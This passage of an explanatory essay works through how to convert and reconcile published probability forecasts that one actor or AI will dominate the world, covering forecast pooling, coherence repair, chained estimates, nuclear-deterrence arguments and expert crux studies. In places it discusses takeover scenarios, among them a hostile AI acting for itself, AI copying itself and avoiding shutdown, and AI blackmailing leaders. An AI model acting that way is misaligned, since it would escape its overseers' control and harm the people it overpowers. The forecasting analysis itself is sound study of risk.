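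Some published figures limit the overall probability without any weights. The same survey asked for the probability, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If every expert thinks that progress in between carries a risk in between, each one's overall probability lies between their own two answers. The median overall probability then lies between 2 and 10 per cent, because medians preserve order. A survey that asked for the chance of dominance after a slow takeoff and after a fast one would give similar limits.

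Groups can also report a range instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss pools that keep every member's opinion and all the compromises between them. For Ann and Bob, the range is 8 to 18 per cent for dominance, and 20 to 80 per cent for dominance given AGI, whether they update before or after pooling. This avoids the problem of order, but the range is often wide, and one member with an extreme estimate can widen it further.

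### Four answers that have to fit together

*AGI Predictions*, a November 2020 post on LessWrong, invited readers to click on their probabilities for a list of questions. One was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Another was whether takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, meaning that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Two others were the probability of catastrophe given a slow takeoff and given a fast one.

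A commenter noticed that, by the law of total probability, three of these answers determine the fourth. Their intuition for the last one, apparently the chance of catastrophe after a fast takeoff, was about 0.41, but their other three answers implied 0.476, so they decided to enter that instead. Someone replied that this was the wrong correction, because the order of the questions in the post was no reason to trust the last answer least. They argued that a reader should revise all four answers until they are consistent with one another and as intuitive as possible.

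The reply is right, and arithmetic gives a further reason. The calculation finds the last answer by subtraction:

P(C | fast) = (P(C) − P(C | slow)P(slow)) / (1 − P(slow)).

If a slow takeoff has an 80 per cent chance, a one-point error in the overall chance of catastrophe becomes a five-point error in the result.

But the commenter may have been consistent. The formula treats every future without a slow takeoff as a fast one, but output might never double in either four years or one. This could happen because nobody builds AGI or because, as another participant thought quite likely, AI kills everyone before output can grow that fast. Suppose someone gives a slow takeoff, a fast one and neither probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and puts the chance of catastrophe in each at 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 36 per cent (0.10 + 0.08 + 0.18). Because the formula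 omits the third possibility, it gives a 52 per cent chance of catastrophe after a fast takeoff, 12 points above what this consistent person believes. Similarly, 0.476 could be the commenter's average over all futures without a slow takeoff. If "fast" and "neither" were equally likely, a chance of catastrophe of 0.41 in the first and 0.54 in the second would explain both numbers.

The post's original question was when output *growth* would double, so a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year would have counted. After a reader pointed out this mistake, corrected versions appeared in the post beside the old ones.

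If neither a missing branch nor a misread question explains an inconsistency, the answers need repair. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, describes a natural method, replacing the stated answers with the closest coherent ones, where "closest" can mean the smallest sum of squared changes. One of his experts gives a probability of 0.5 to an influenza pandemic and 0.1 to no pandemic. These should add up to 1, so he adds 0.2 to each and gets 0.7 and 0.3.

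The same principle works for the four takeoff answers, although the formula multiplies some of them together and you have to search for the solution with a spreadsheet. The commenter didn't give their other three answers, but those in the table below would produce 0.476. The table assumes that every takeoff is either slow or fast.

| | Stated | Changing only the last answer | Smallest joint change |
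|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe overall | 44% | 44% | 40.9% |
| Slow takeoff | 16% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Catastrophe, given slow | 25% | 25% | 25.5% |
| Catastrophe, given fast | 41% | 47.6% | 43.7% |

The joint repair moves no answer by more than about three points. It mechanically replaces the reflection recommended in the reply, and it treats all four answers as equally reliable. Someone who has thought about takeoff speed for years but about catastrophe for ten seconds should adjust their answers about catastrophe more.

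For groups, the repair method affects whether it matters if answers are repaired before or after they are combined. Pettigrew proves that if people average their probabilities over a set of exclusive outcomes, adding the same amount to each answer gives the same result before or after averaging. Scaling the answers up in proportion does not. His second expert gives the pandemic 0.2 and its absence 0.6. With equal weights, the additive repair gives a pandemic 50 per cent in either order, whereas proportional scaling gives 54 per cent if each expert's answers are repaired first and 50 per cent if the averages are repaired. If the probabilities are pooled geometrically instead, proportional scaling gives the same result in either order.

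A check can uncover unstated implications as well as incoherence. In the same thread, Kokotajlo put the probability of catastrophe at 53 per cent, or 93 per cent if the existing community of AI safety researchers stopped work. Another reader worked out that this implied about a 43 per cent chance that the community averts a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and only a 7 per cent chance that the world is safe without it. Kokotajlo said he had answered quickly, but after thinking again he kept the 7 per cent.

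### Chained estimates

Some forecasts multiply a long series of steps. For dominance, the steps might be that AGI arrives, one project pulls far ahead, its leaders try to dominate and they succeed. The rule for multiplying is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and it continues in the same way for longer chains. Every probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened.

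*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, is the best-known chain of this kind about AI. It lists about ten necessary steps in software, hardware and politics. The essay assigns a probability of 60 per cent to suitable algorithms, 40 per cent to a way of training them quickly enough, 16 per cent to running costs low enough to compete with human workers, and 46 per cent to a sufficient expansion of chip production and power. Multiplying these four gives 1.8 per cent, and including the remaining steps lowers the result to 0.4 per cent.

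Probabilities of dependent steps can be multiplied if each estimate is conditional on success in the earlier steps. One critic objected that the steps must be independent. These steps plainly aren't, since cheap AGI would make investors rush to build chip factories. The essay's defenders answered that the 46 per cent for chips already assumed success in the earlier steps, and that their unconditional forecast would be much lower. If it were 5 per cent, for example, multiplying it by the 16 per cent for running costs would give 0.8 per cent for the pair, compared with 7.4 per cent using the conditional figure.

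So the chain has the right form, but it is harder to tell whether the numbers are truly conditional. To estimate a later stage, people must imagine that several unlikely things have already happened, which is difficult. They tend to give each stage a moderate probability and end up with a tiny product, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. The essay's defenders acknowledged the risk. Small errors at each stage compound in a long chain. Ten steps of 58 per cent give 0.4 per cent, while ten steps of 68 per cent give 2 per cent, five times as much.

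Conditioning is harder still because the probability for training depends on when the algorithms arrive. The defenders noted that if the algorithms arrived in 2038, only four years would be left for training. The 40 per cent for training therefore has to be an average over the possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is.

Another critic's objection survives even perfect conditioning. A chain counts only the futures in which every step succeeds, but AGI might arrive although one of them failed. Software far more efficient than the brain could make up for a shortage of chips, and AI that automated research could solve robotics later. The critic compared the method to asking whether the total of five random scores will be above average, which has a chance of one half, and answering with the chance that all five scores are, which is about 3 per cent. The defenders denied ruling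 out AI that outperforms the brain. To be complete, though, the calculation needs a second term:

P(U) = P(every step succeeds) + P(U, although some step fails).

The LessWrong thread left out this branch too. The second term would be zero if every listed step were necessary, and it grows with the number of steps AGI could do without. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates imply about a 27 per cent chance of AGI by 2043. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but the difference in definition would have to be enormous to explain a gap of nearly seventyfold.

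Multiplying a panel's average probabilities for each step can give a different result from averaging the panellists' own totals. Suppose one panellist gives each of four steps a 90 per cent chance and another gives each 30 per cent, both assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Their totals are 66 and 1 per cent, which average 33 per cent. The average for each step is 60 per cent, and multiplying four of those gives 13 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure here because the same panellist gives the higher probability at every step.

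## Published estimates converted, and the disagreements that remain

Most of the worked examples so far used invented forecasters, because few real ones publish enough numbers. The table below applies the same steps to published figures. The entries under "Assumptions added" are guesses that no forecaster in the table has endorsed, and each range holds only if its assumptions are correct. A range covers every value the assumptions allow but doesn't show which is most likely.

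The medians of pooled forecasts also hide a wide spread. In July 2025 the middle half of answers to Metaculus' *will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) ranged from 1 to 14 per cent. The table uses a later median of 6 per cent.

| Source | Published | Event | Condition | Assumptions added | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* | 17% | One nation uses an overwhelming lead and humanity keeps control | Superintelligence arrives (nearly certain) | Every bid that avoids catastrophe succeeds, and no other human actor dominates; one AI rules after anywhere from none to all of the catastrophes | 17% | 17 to 75% |
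| Anthis | 75% | One superintelligence becomes stronger than any single government | None stated | That AI goes on to dominate everyone, and nothing else does; humans control it wherever human society survives | 45 to 70% | 75% |
| *There will be only one superintelligence* | 64% | Same as Anthis | None stated, probably arrival | That AI goes on to dominate everyone, and nothing else does; superintelligence has an 80 to 100% chance of arriving | 0 to 64% | 51 to 64% |
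| Davidson | 10% | Coup in the United States within 30 years | None | Half of successful coups lead to world domination | At least 5% | At least 5% |
| *AI risk reward a simple model* | 19% | One to five top AI agents | AGI | AGI has an 80% chance; only a lone top agent can dominate | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15% |
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | About 20% | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Such a catastrophe has a 25% chance; the AI uses its ability | No information | At least 5% |
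| Metaculus, singleton | 33% | One AI system produces over half of world output | Transformative AI | Cannot be converted | | |
| Metaculus, company | 6% | One AI company dominates the world economy | AGI, no extinction | Cannot be converted | | |
| Metaculus, military power | 6% | An AI company is a military power five years after AGI | AGI, no extinction | Cannot be converted; caps the company route at that date | | |
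| Brandt and Segal | 46% | Respondents leaning towards two or three developers in 2035 | None | Not a probability | | |
| CFG's scenarios | None | One ending in ten has a clear single ruler | None | Not a probability | | |

Five of the eleven rows give no range. Converting the two questions about the world economy would require an estimate of the chance that whoever dominates production also rules. A reasonable person could put that almost anywhere between zero and one, so the assumption would decide the answer. The statement that Anthis and the Manifold traders judged also only partly overlaps with the shared event. But an AI that has no equal and is stronger than the American government is fairly close to a ruler, so assuming that it rules is tolerable, though this probably makes both rows too high.

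The converted figures are spread about as widely as the published ones, but fewer of them conflict. The estimate of "at least 5 per cent" is compatible with every other row. In the wide count, the 19 per cent model, which predicts many top agents, gives at most 15 per cent, just below Jurkovic's minimum of 17 and far below the figures for Anthis and the Manifold market. Those two figures differ from each other by at least 11 points. In the narrow count, Anthis's 45 to 70 per cent is well above both Jurkovic's 17 and the 19 per cent model's maximum of 15.

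### The 17 per cent and the 75 per cent

Jurkovic and Anthis published figures that differ by 58 percentage points. In the wide count, this gap could be zero, because Jurkovic's total also reaches 75 per cent if a single AI ends up in charge after every catastrophe.

The estimates differ again under the narrow count. Anthis gives a 30 per cent chance of AGI leading to the extinction of human society. Even if all those extinctions happened under a single superintelligence, human society would survive in 45 of his 75 futures with one superintelligence. If extinction were equally likely with one superintelligence or several, human society would survive in about 53 of them. Jurkovic's figure is 17 per cent, so the gap is at least 28 points.

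But Anthis's "extinction" leaves out futures in which people survive without any power, which Jurkovic counts as catastrophes. In a footnote, Anthis describes alignment as a spectrum and says his figure is only a rough attempt to capture what people usually have in mind. One of his in-between cases, a society of digital minds organised around one human's goals, belongs in the narrow count. Another, a society of digital minds organised around a pointless goal like making as many paperclips as possible, probably belongs only in the wide count.

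One person could hold both men's published beliefs:

| What happens | Futures in 100 | Jurkovic's category | Anthis's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nation rules with a single superintelligence | 17 | Unipolar | True |
| One AI rules and human society survives | 28 | Catastrophe | True |
| One AI rules and human society is extinct | 30 | Catastrophe | True |
| Several powers balance one another | 25 | Multipolar | False |

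The statement about one superintelligence is true in 75 of these futures and extinction happens in 30, as Anthis estimates. Jurkovic's 17, 25 and 58 also fit. The narrow gap closes completely if Anthis gives 28 per cent to a single AI ruling over survivors, but his list doesn't show whether he does. His footnote mentions many scenarios in which people get roughly what they want, which suggests that he would give some of the 45 points to those scenarios.

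If Anthis gives the middle row much less than 28, the two men disagree about safety. Jurkovic's narrow count would reach Anthis's minimum of 45 per cent (2/3 × 0.675) if he thought that 67.5 per cent of bids for dominance avoid catastrophe, instead of 25 per cent, even if he kept the same estimate of how often power ends up in one place.

The events still don't match perfectly. In one of Jurkovic's multipolar stories, the nuclear states move all advanced AI development into a single complex of data centres and build one superintelligence there, designed to please all their governments. Anthis's statement would be true in that world, although nobody has conquered anybody. If one of the three multipolar futures in twelve went this way, Jurkovic could give Anthis's statement as much as 83 per cent (10 of 12), more than Anthis does. If Anthis was counting such worlds, part of his 75 per cent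 belongs in neither the narrow nor the wide count.

### The swap test

Replacing one of Jurkovic's beliefs and recalculating is a swap test, which shows how much of the gap between two forecasters comes from a particular belief. The test replaces one forecaster's figure for that belief with the other's, keeps everything else the same, and measures how much closer their totals become.

We can apply the test to takeoff speed using two hypothetical people. Priya, from the section on fast takeoffs, thinks a fast takeoff has a 25 per cent chance, and Hugo thinks it has a 60 per cent chance.

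| | Priya | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 25% | 60% |
| One actor dominates, if fast | 80% | 90% |
| One actor dominates, if slow | 10% | 30% |
| One actor dominates, overall | 27.5% | 66% |

Priya's and Hugo's totals are 38.5 points apart. If Priya adopts Hugo's 60 per cent and keeps her other beliefs, her total rises to 52 per cent (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10), which closes 24.5 points, or 64 per cent of the gap. If Hugo adopts Priya's 25 per cent instead, his total falls to 45 per cent, which closes 21 points, or 55 per cent.

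The two results differ because takeoff speed matters more to Priya. A fast takeoff adds 70 points to her chance of dominance and only 60 to Hugo's. Averaging the two swaps splits the gap exactly:

gap = (difference in takeoff weights × average effect of a fast takeoff) + (whatever the other beliefs contribute)

38.5 = (35 × 0.65) + 15.75

Their disagreement about takeoff speed therefore accounts for about 23 of the 38.5 points. Of the other 16, about 11.5 come from slow takeoffs, where Hugo puts the probability of dominance at 30 per cent and Priya puts it at 10. They disagree more about dominance after a slow takeoff, which forecasters usually leave out, than about dominance after a fast one, which forecasters usually publish.

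One weakness of the test is that a forecaster's beliefs may depend on one another. Priya's 80 per cent applies to the fast takeoffs she can imagine, perhaps ones caused by a secret breakthrough at one laboratory. If Hugo expects fast takeoffs because AGI will turn out to be easy for everyone, Priya might put the chance of dominance much lower than 80 per cent in that kind of takeoff. A careful tester would ask her for the conditional again after the swap.

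Swapping one source's belief for another's can also widen a gap. Jurkovic treats superintelligence as nearly certain. If he adopted the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, his narrow count would fall from 17 to 13 per cent, further from Anthis's 45 per cent. His near-certainty therefore offsets part of his disagreement with Anthis.

### Which differences survive

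The table sorts the differences by what conversion does to them.

| Difference | Example | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 33% for one AI system producing most output, 6% for one company dominating the economy | Disappears: one person can believe both |
| Time window | 10% for an American coup by 2055, 11 to 23% by 2100 | Disappears when both forecasts end in the same year |
| Survival | Jurkovic's 17% overall, 40% given no catastrophe | Disappears: one belief, stated twice |
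| Unstated arrival of AGI | 75% if superintelligence arrives, 60% overall | Disappears if it has an 80% chance of arriving |
| Takeoff weights | Priya's 27.5%, Hugo's 66% | Shrinks from 38.5 points to about 16 |
| How dangerous a bid for dominance is | Jurkovic's 17%, Anthis's 45% or more | Remains in the narrow count, may vanish in the wide |
| Whether a lead gives dominance | 26% or 3% in the toy model | Remains |

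The first four rows are differences of wording, which a forecaster could remove by adding a sentence. Takeoff weights are a real disagreement, but people can argue about them using data on research speed and computing power. The last row needs more explanation.

### Whether a lead in AI gives dominance

The toy model of takeoff assumed that an actor far enough ahead in AI automatically dominates. Let k be the chance that such a lead really is enough to overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. The model set k to 1 and gave a 29 per cent total chance of dominance. With k at 0.9 the total is 26 per cent, and with k at 0.1 it is 3 per cent. The total cannot exceed k whatever the takeoff weights, so with k at 0.1 it would be at most 10 per cent even if every takeoff lasted a week.

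People who put k high usually start from the feedback loop in AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* claims that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, and even more so once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a strategy in which the winner's AI has to improve itself fast enough to destroy or cripple rivals who may be only slightly behind.

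The leader then has to turn its lead into power, and one way is through economic growth. Forethought argues that a larger economy could outgrow the rest of the world. If it did, the leader would have more factories, weapons and robots than everyone else combined. According to Forethought's summary, an episode of its podcast discusses whether starting first in space would bring lasting advantages, such as scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, and material that never has to be launched from Earth.

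The other route is to disable rivals' nuclear deterrents. Mutually assured destruction works because each side expects the other to retaliate. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates this into three requirements: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons must survive, and the attacker must mind the damage. An attacker needs to defeat only one, for example by killing the leadership, destroying every missile and submarine, or building shelters and missile defences that let its own population survive.

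Pimpale also uses a weaker standard than conquest. On this view, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. Pimpale expects the first usable method to involve technology that people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years, because AI would reach that first and its owner would have reason not to wait. People have foreseen weapons that far ahead before. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

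The political scientist James Fearon makes a detailed case for a low k in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny fraction of its economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had an ally of similar strength. Now the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, and its huge military and economic advantage hasn't stopped the country's weapons programme. Fearon thinks this would not change if AI made the American economy many times larger.

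He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

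Fearon thinks neither is likely. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same moment, and thousands of steps would all have to work. It could not rehearse the operation against the real target, so he doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success. The target could also respond by building decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or choosing its moves at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. It could hide warheads on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's cities in advance, which a missile shield would not stop.

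Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and a hundred mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 is 33 per cent (0.99¹¹⁰). To raise it to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each. These numbers are invented, and real failures would be linked, since one flaw in the tracking software could save every target and perfect tracking could expose them all. But the example shows why an attacker can still be far from safe after a large improvement in targeting.

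Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made a similar case to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin any victory. They think the most plausible use of AI here is perhaps cyberattacks on the networks that link leaders to their weapons, since a bunker hundreds of metres underground is safe from a missile but its communications may not be. Fearon answers that such an attack would only gain time, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

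Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a state with the ability would use it. A president told that an AI had located every Chinese warhead might not believe it, and might not order the strike if he did. Pimpale recounts that senior American officers advocated a preventive war in the early Cold War, when only the United States had a practical nuclear arsenal, and that Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. Jurkovic disagrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani. He finds it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to secure their influence. Pimpale's example supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani, but it is only one case.

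Rivals might also act before the lead becomes decisive. Pimpale notes that secrets leak, and that attackers could easily sabotage today's advanced AI projects, physically or by hacking. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters as much as what it can do. A government that fears losing its deterrent may attack a rival's AI programme even if Fearon is right and the deterrent was never in danger. Such a strike makes a single winner less likely, but it could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

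Believers in a high k have replies. Jurkovic thinks a state could hide a superintelligence project, partly because earlier AI systems would help with information security and persuasion. Winter-Levy concedes that a sudden jump in how well a state's AI processes the intelligence it already collects could be invisible to others. He thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, which would open a dangerous window. So k probably rises with the speed of takeoff. Even in a fast takeoff, Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

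The most damaging reply may be Fearon's own exception. He admits that AI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders would defeat his countermeasures, though he doubts it will exist. Jurkovic lists "superpersuasion" among the ways a leading state might get its demands met. Fearon fairly complains that no discussion of policy is possible if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, but someone who thinks superintelligence will find methods that nobody has imagined has no reason to accept a list of known obstacles as complete. The two sides can therefore agree on most of the facts and still give very different values of k.

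Fearon's argument is strongest against a state that plans to win by force and values its own cities. It is weaker against an AI acting for itself, a case on which he says he has no considered view. Deterrence depends on the attacker minding the damage, and a hostile AI might not mind losing New York, though it would presumably mind losing the data centres and power stations it runs on. Someone convinced by Fearon should therefore lower the narrow count a great deal and the wide count by less.

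A failed first strike doesn't count as dominance. If a leader trusted an AI's prediction of a 95 per cent chance of success and attacked, the other 5 per cent would be nuclear war, which counts as a catastrophe. People who think leaders are reckless should therefore raise their estimates of both dominance and catastrophe.

### How much conditions explain

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe would agree once they assumed the same things. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 participants tried to find the conditions that divided them. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

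Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent. Participants read background material, debated online and held moderated one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's was 20 per cent.

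Part of the move from 25 to 20 was unrelated to the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. Misunderstanding did not explain the gap between the groups, since each could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts for 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5 per cent,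 from 22.7 to about 21.5 points.

Different things would change the two groups' minds. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of AI seeking power or to the development of lethal technologies. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about whether researchers learn to align AI with human values. They would also worry less if years passed without AI showing the abilities in the METR question. The much-debated near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes for both groups.

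Probability limits how much any crux could reduce disagreement, so a 5 per cent reduction is less of a failure than it sounds. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a moderately useful crux. A concerned participant at 25 per cent would move to 6.2 per cent if some event happened and 29.7 if it didn't, and a sceptic at 1 per cent would move to 3.37 or 0.41. Both give the event a 20 per cent chance. Suppose it was the same event. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to about 3 if it happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't, so the expected gap is still 24 points (0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3). Two people who agree on how likely an event is cannot expect it to bring them closer on average, and if one of the outcomes would reverse which of them is more worried, the average gap grows. A crux can narrow the gap on average only if they also disagree about how likely it is.

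Conditioning on AGI's arrival did not narrow the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI better than humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent, so a swap test on those figures would leave the gap almost unchanged. Changing the event to AI killing over 60 per cent of humanity within five years had a larger effect. The medians were 1 per cent for the sceptics and 32 per cent for the concerned group, which reduced the ratio between them from more than 160 to 32, although the gap in percentage points grew.

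The time window made the biggest difference. The groups gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent, to AI causing at least one of several terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The participants disagreed less about whether AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous than about how fast and how soon it would do so.

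Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to differences in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that smarter species have often driven others extinct when they arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The dispute over dominance is similar. Fearon reasons from eighty years of nuclear history, while people who expect a decisive lead reason from a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen run to completion.

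The cruxes might have been weak only because the participants hadn't found good ones. To look for better ones more systematically, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events, at least 10 per cent likely, that would change their estimate of the chance that AI will reduce humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own estimates would change if it happened or didn't.

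The researchers scored each question by how much learning its answer would shift a forecaster's estimate on average, as a percentage of the shift from learning the final answer. An event that would greatly change the estimate but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, the new ones scored nine times as high on average as popular questions about AI on two forecasting websites. Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, the new ones scored eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

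The highest-scoring question, at 6.3 per cent, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual. The second, at 3.6 per cent, was closer to the subject of dominance. It was about AI systems taking away basic freedoms by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5 per cent of a country's voters out of a national election. The best of the popular questions scored only 0.28 per cent. One about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14 per cent, so learning that AGI had arrived would barely change these superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction.

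Eight forecasters are a small sample, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the forecasters were making very quick judgements about unlikely events decades away. The experts were worried and the superforecasters were mostly sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry. Still, the result suggests that the conditions people usually attach to AI forecasts are popular for reasons other than how much they explain.

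Neither study asked whether one actor would dominate. It might help resolve that dispute to learn whether, by 2030, some navy can use AI to follow all of a rival's submarines for a month, since the answer would presumably change both Fearon's and Pimpale's estimates. But a navy with that ability would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the evidence that would change their estimates most might never be published.
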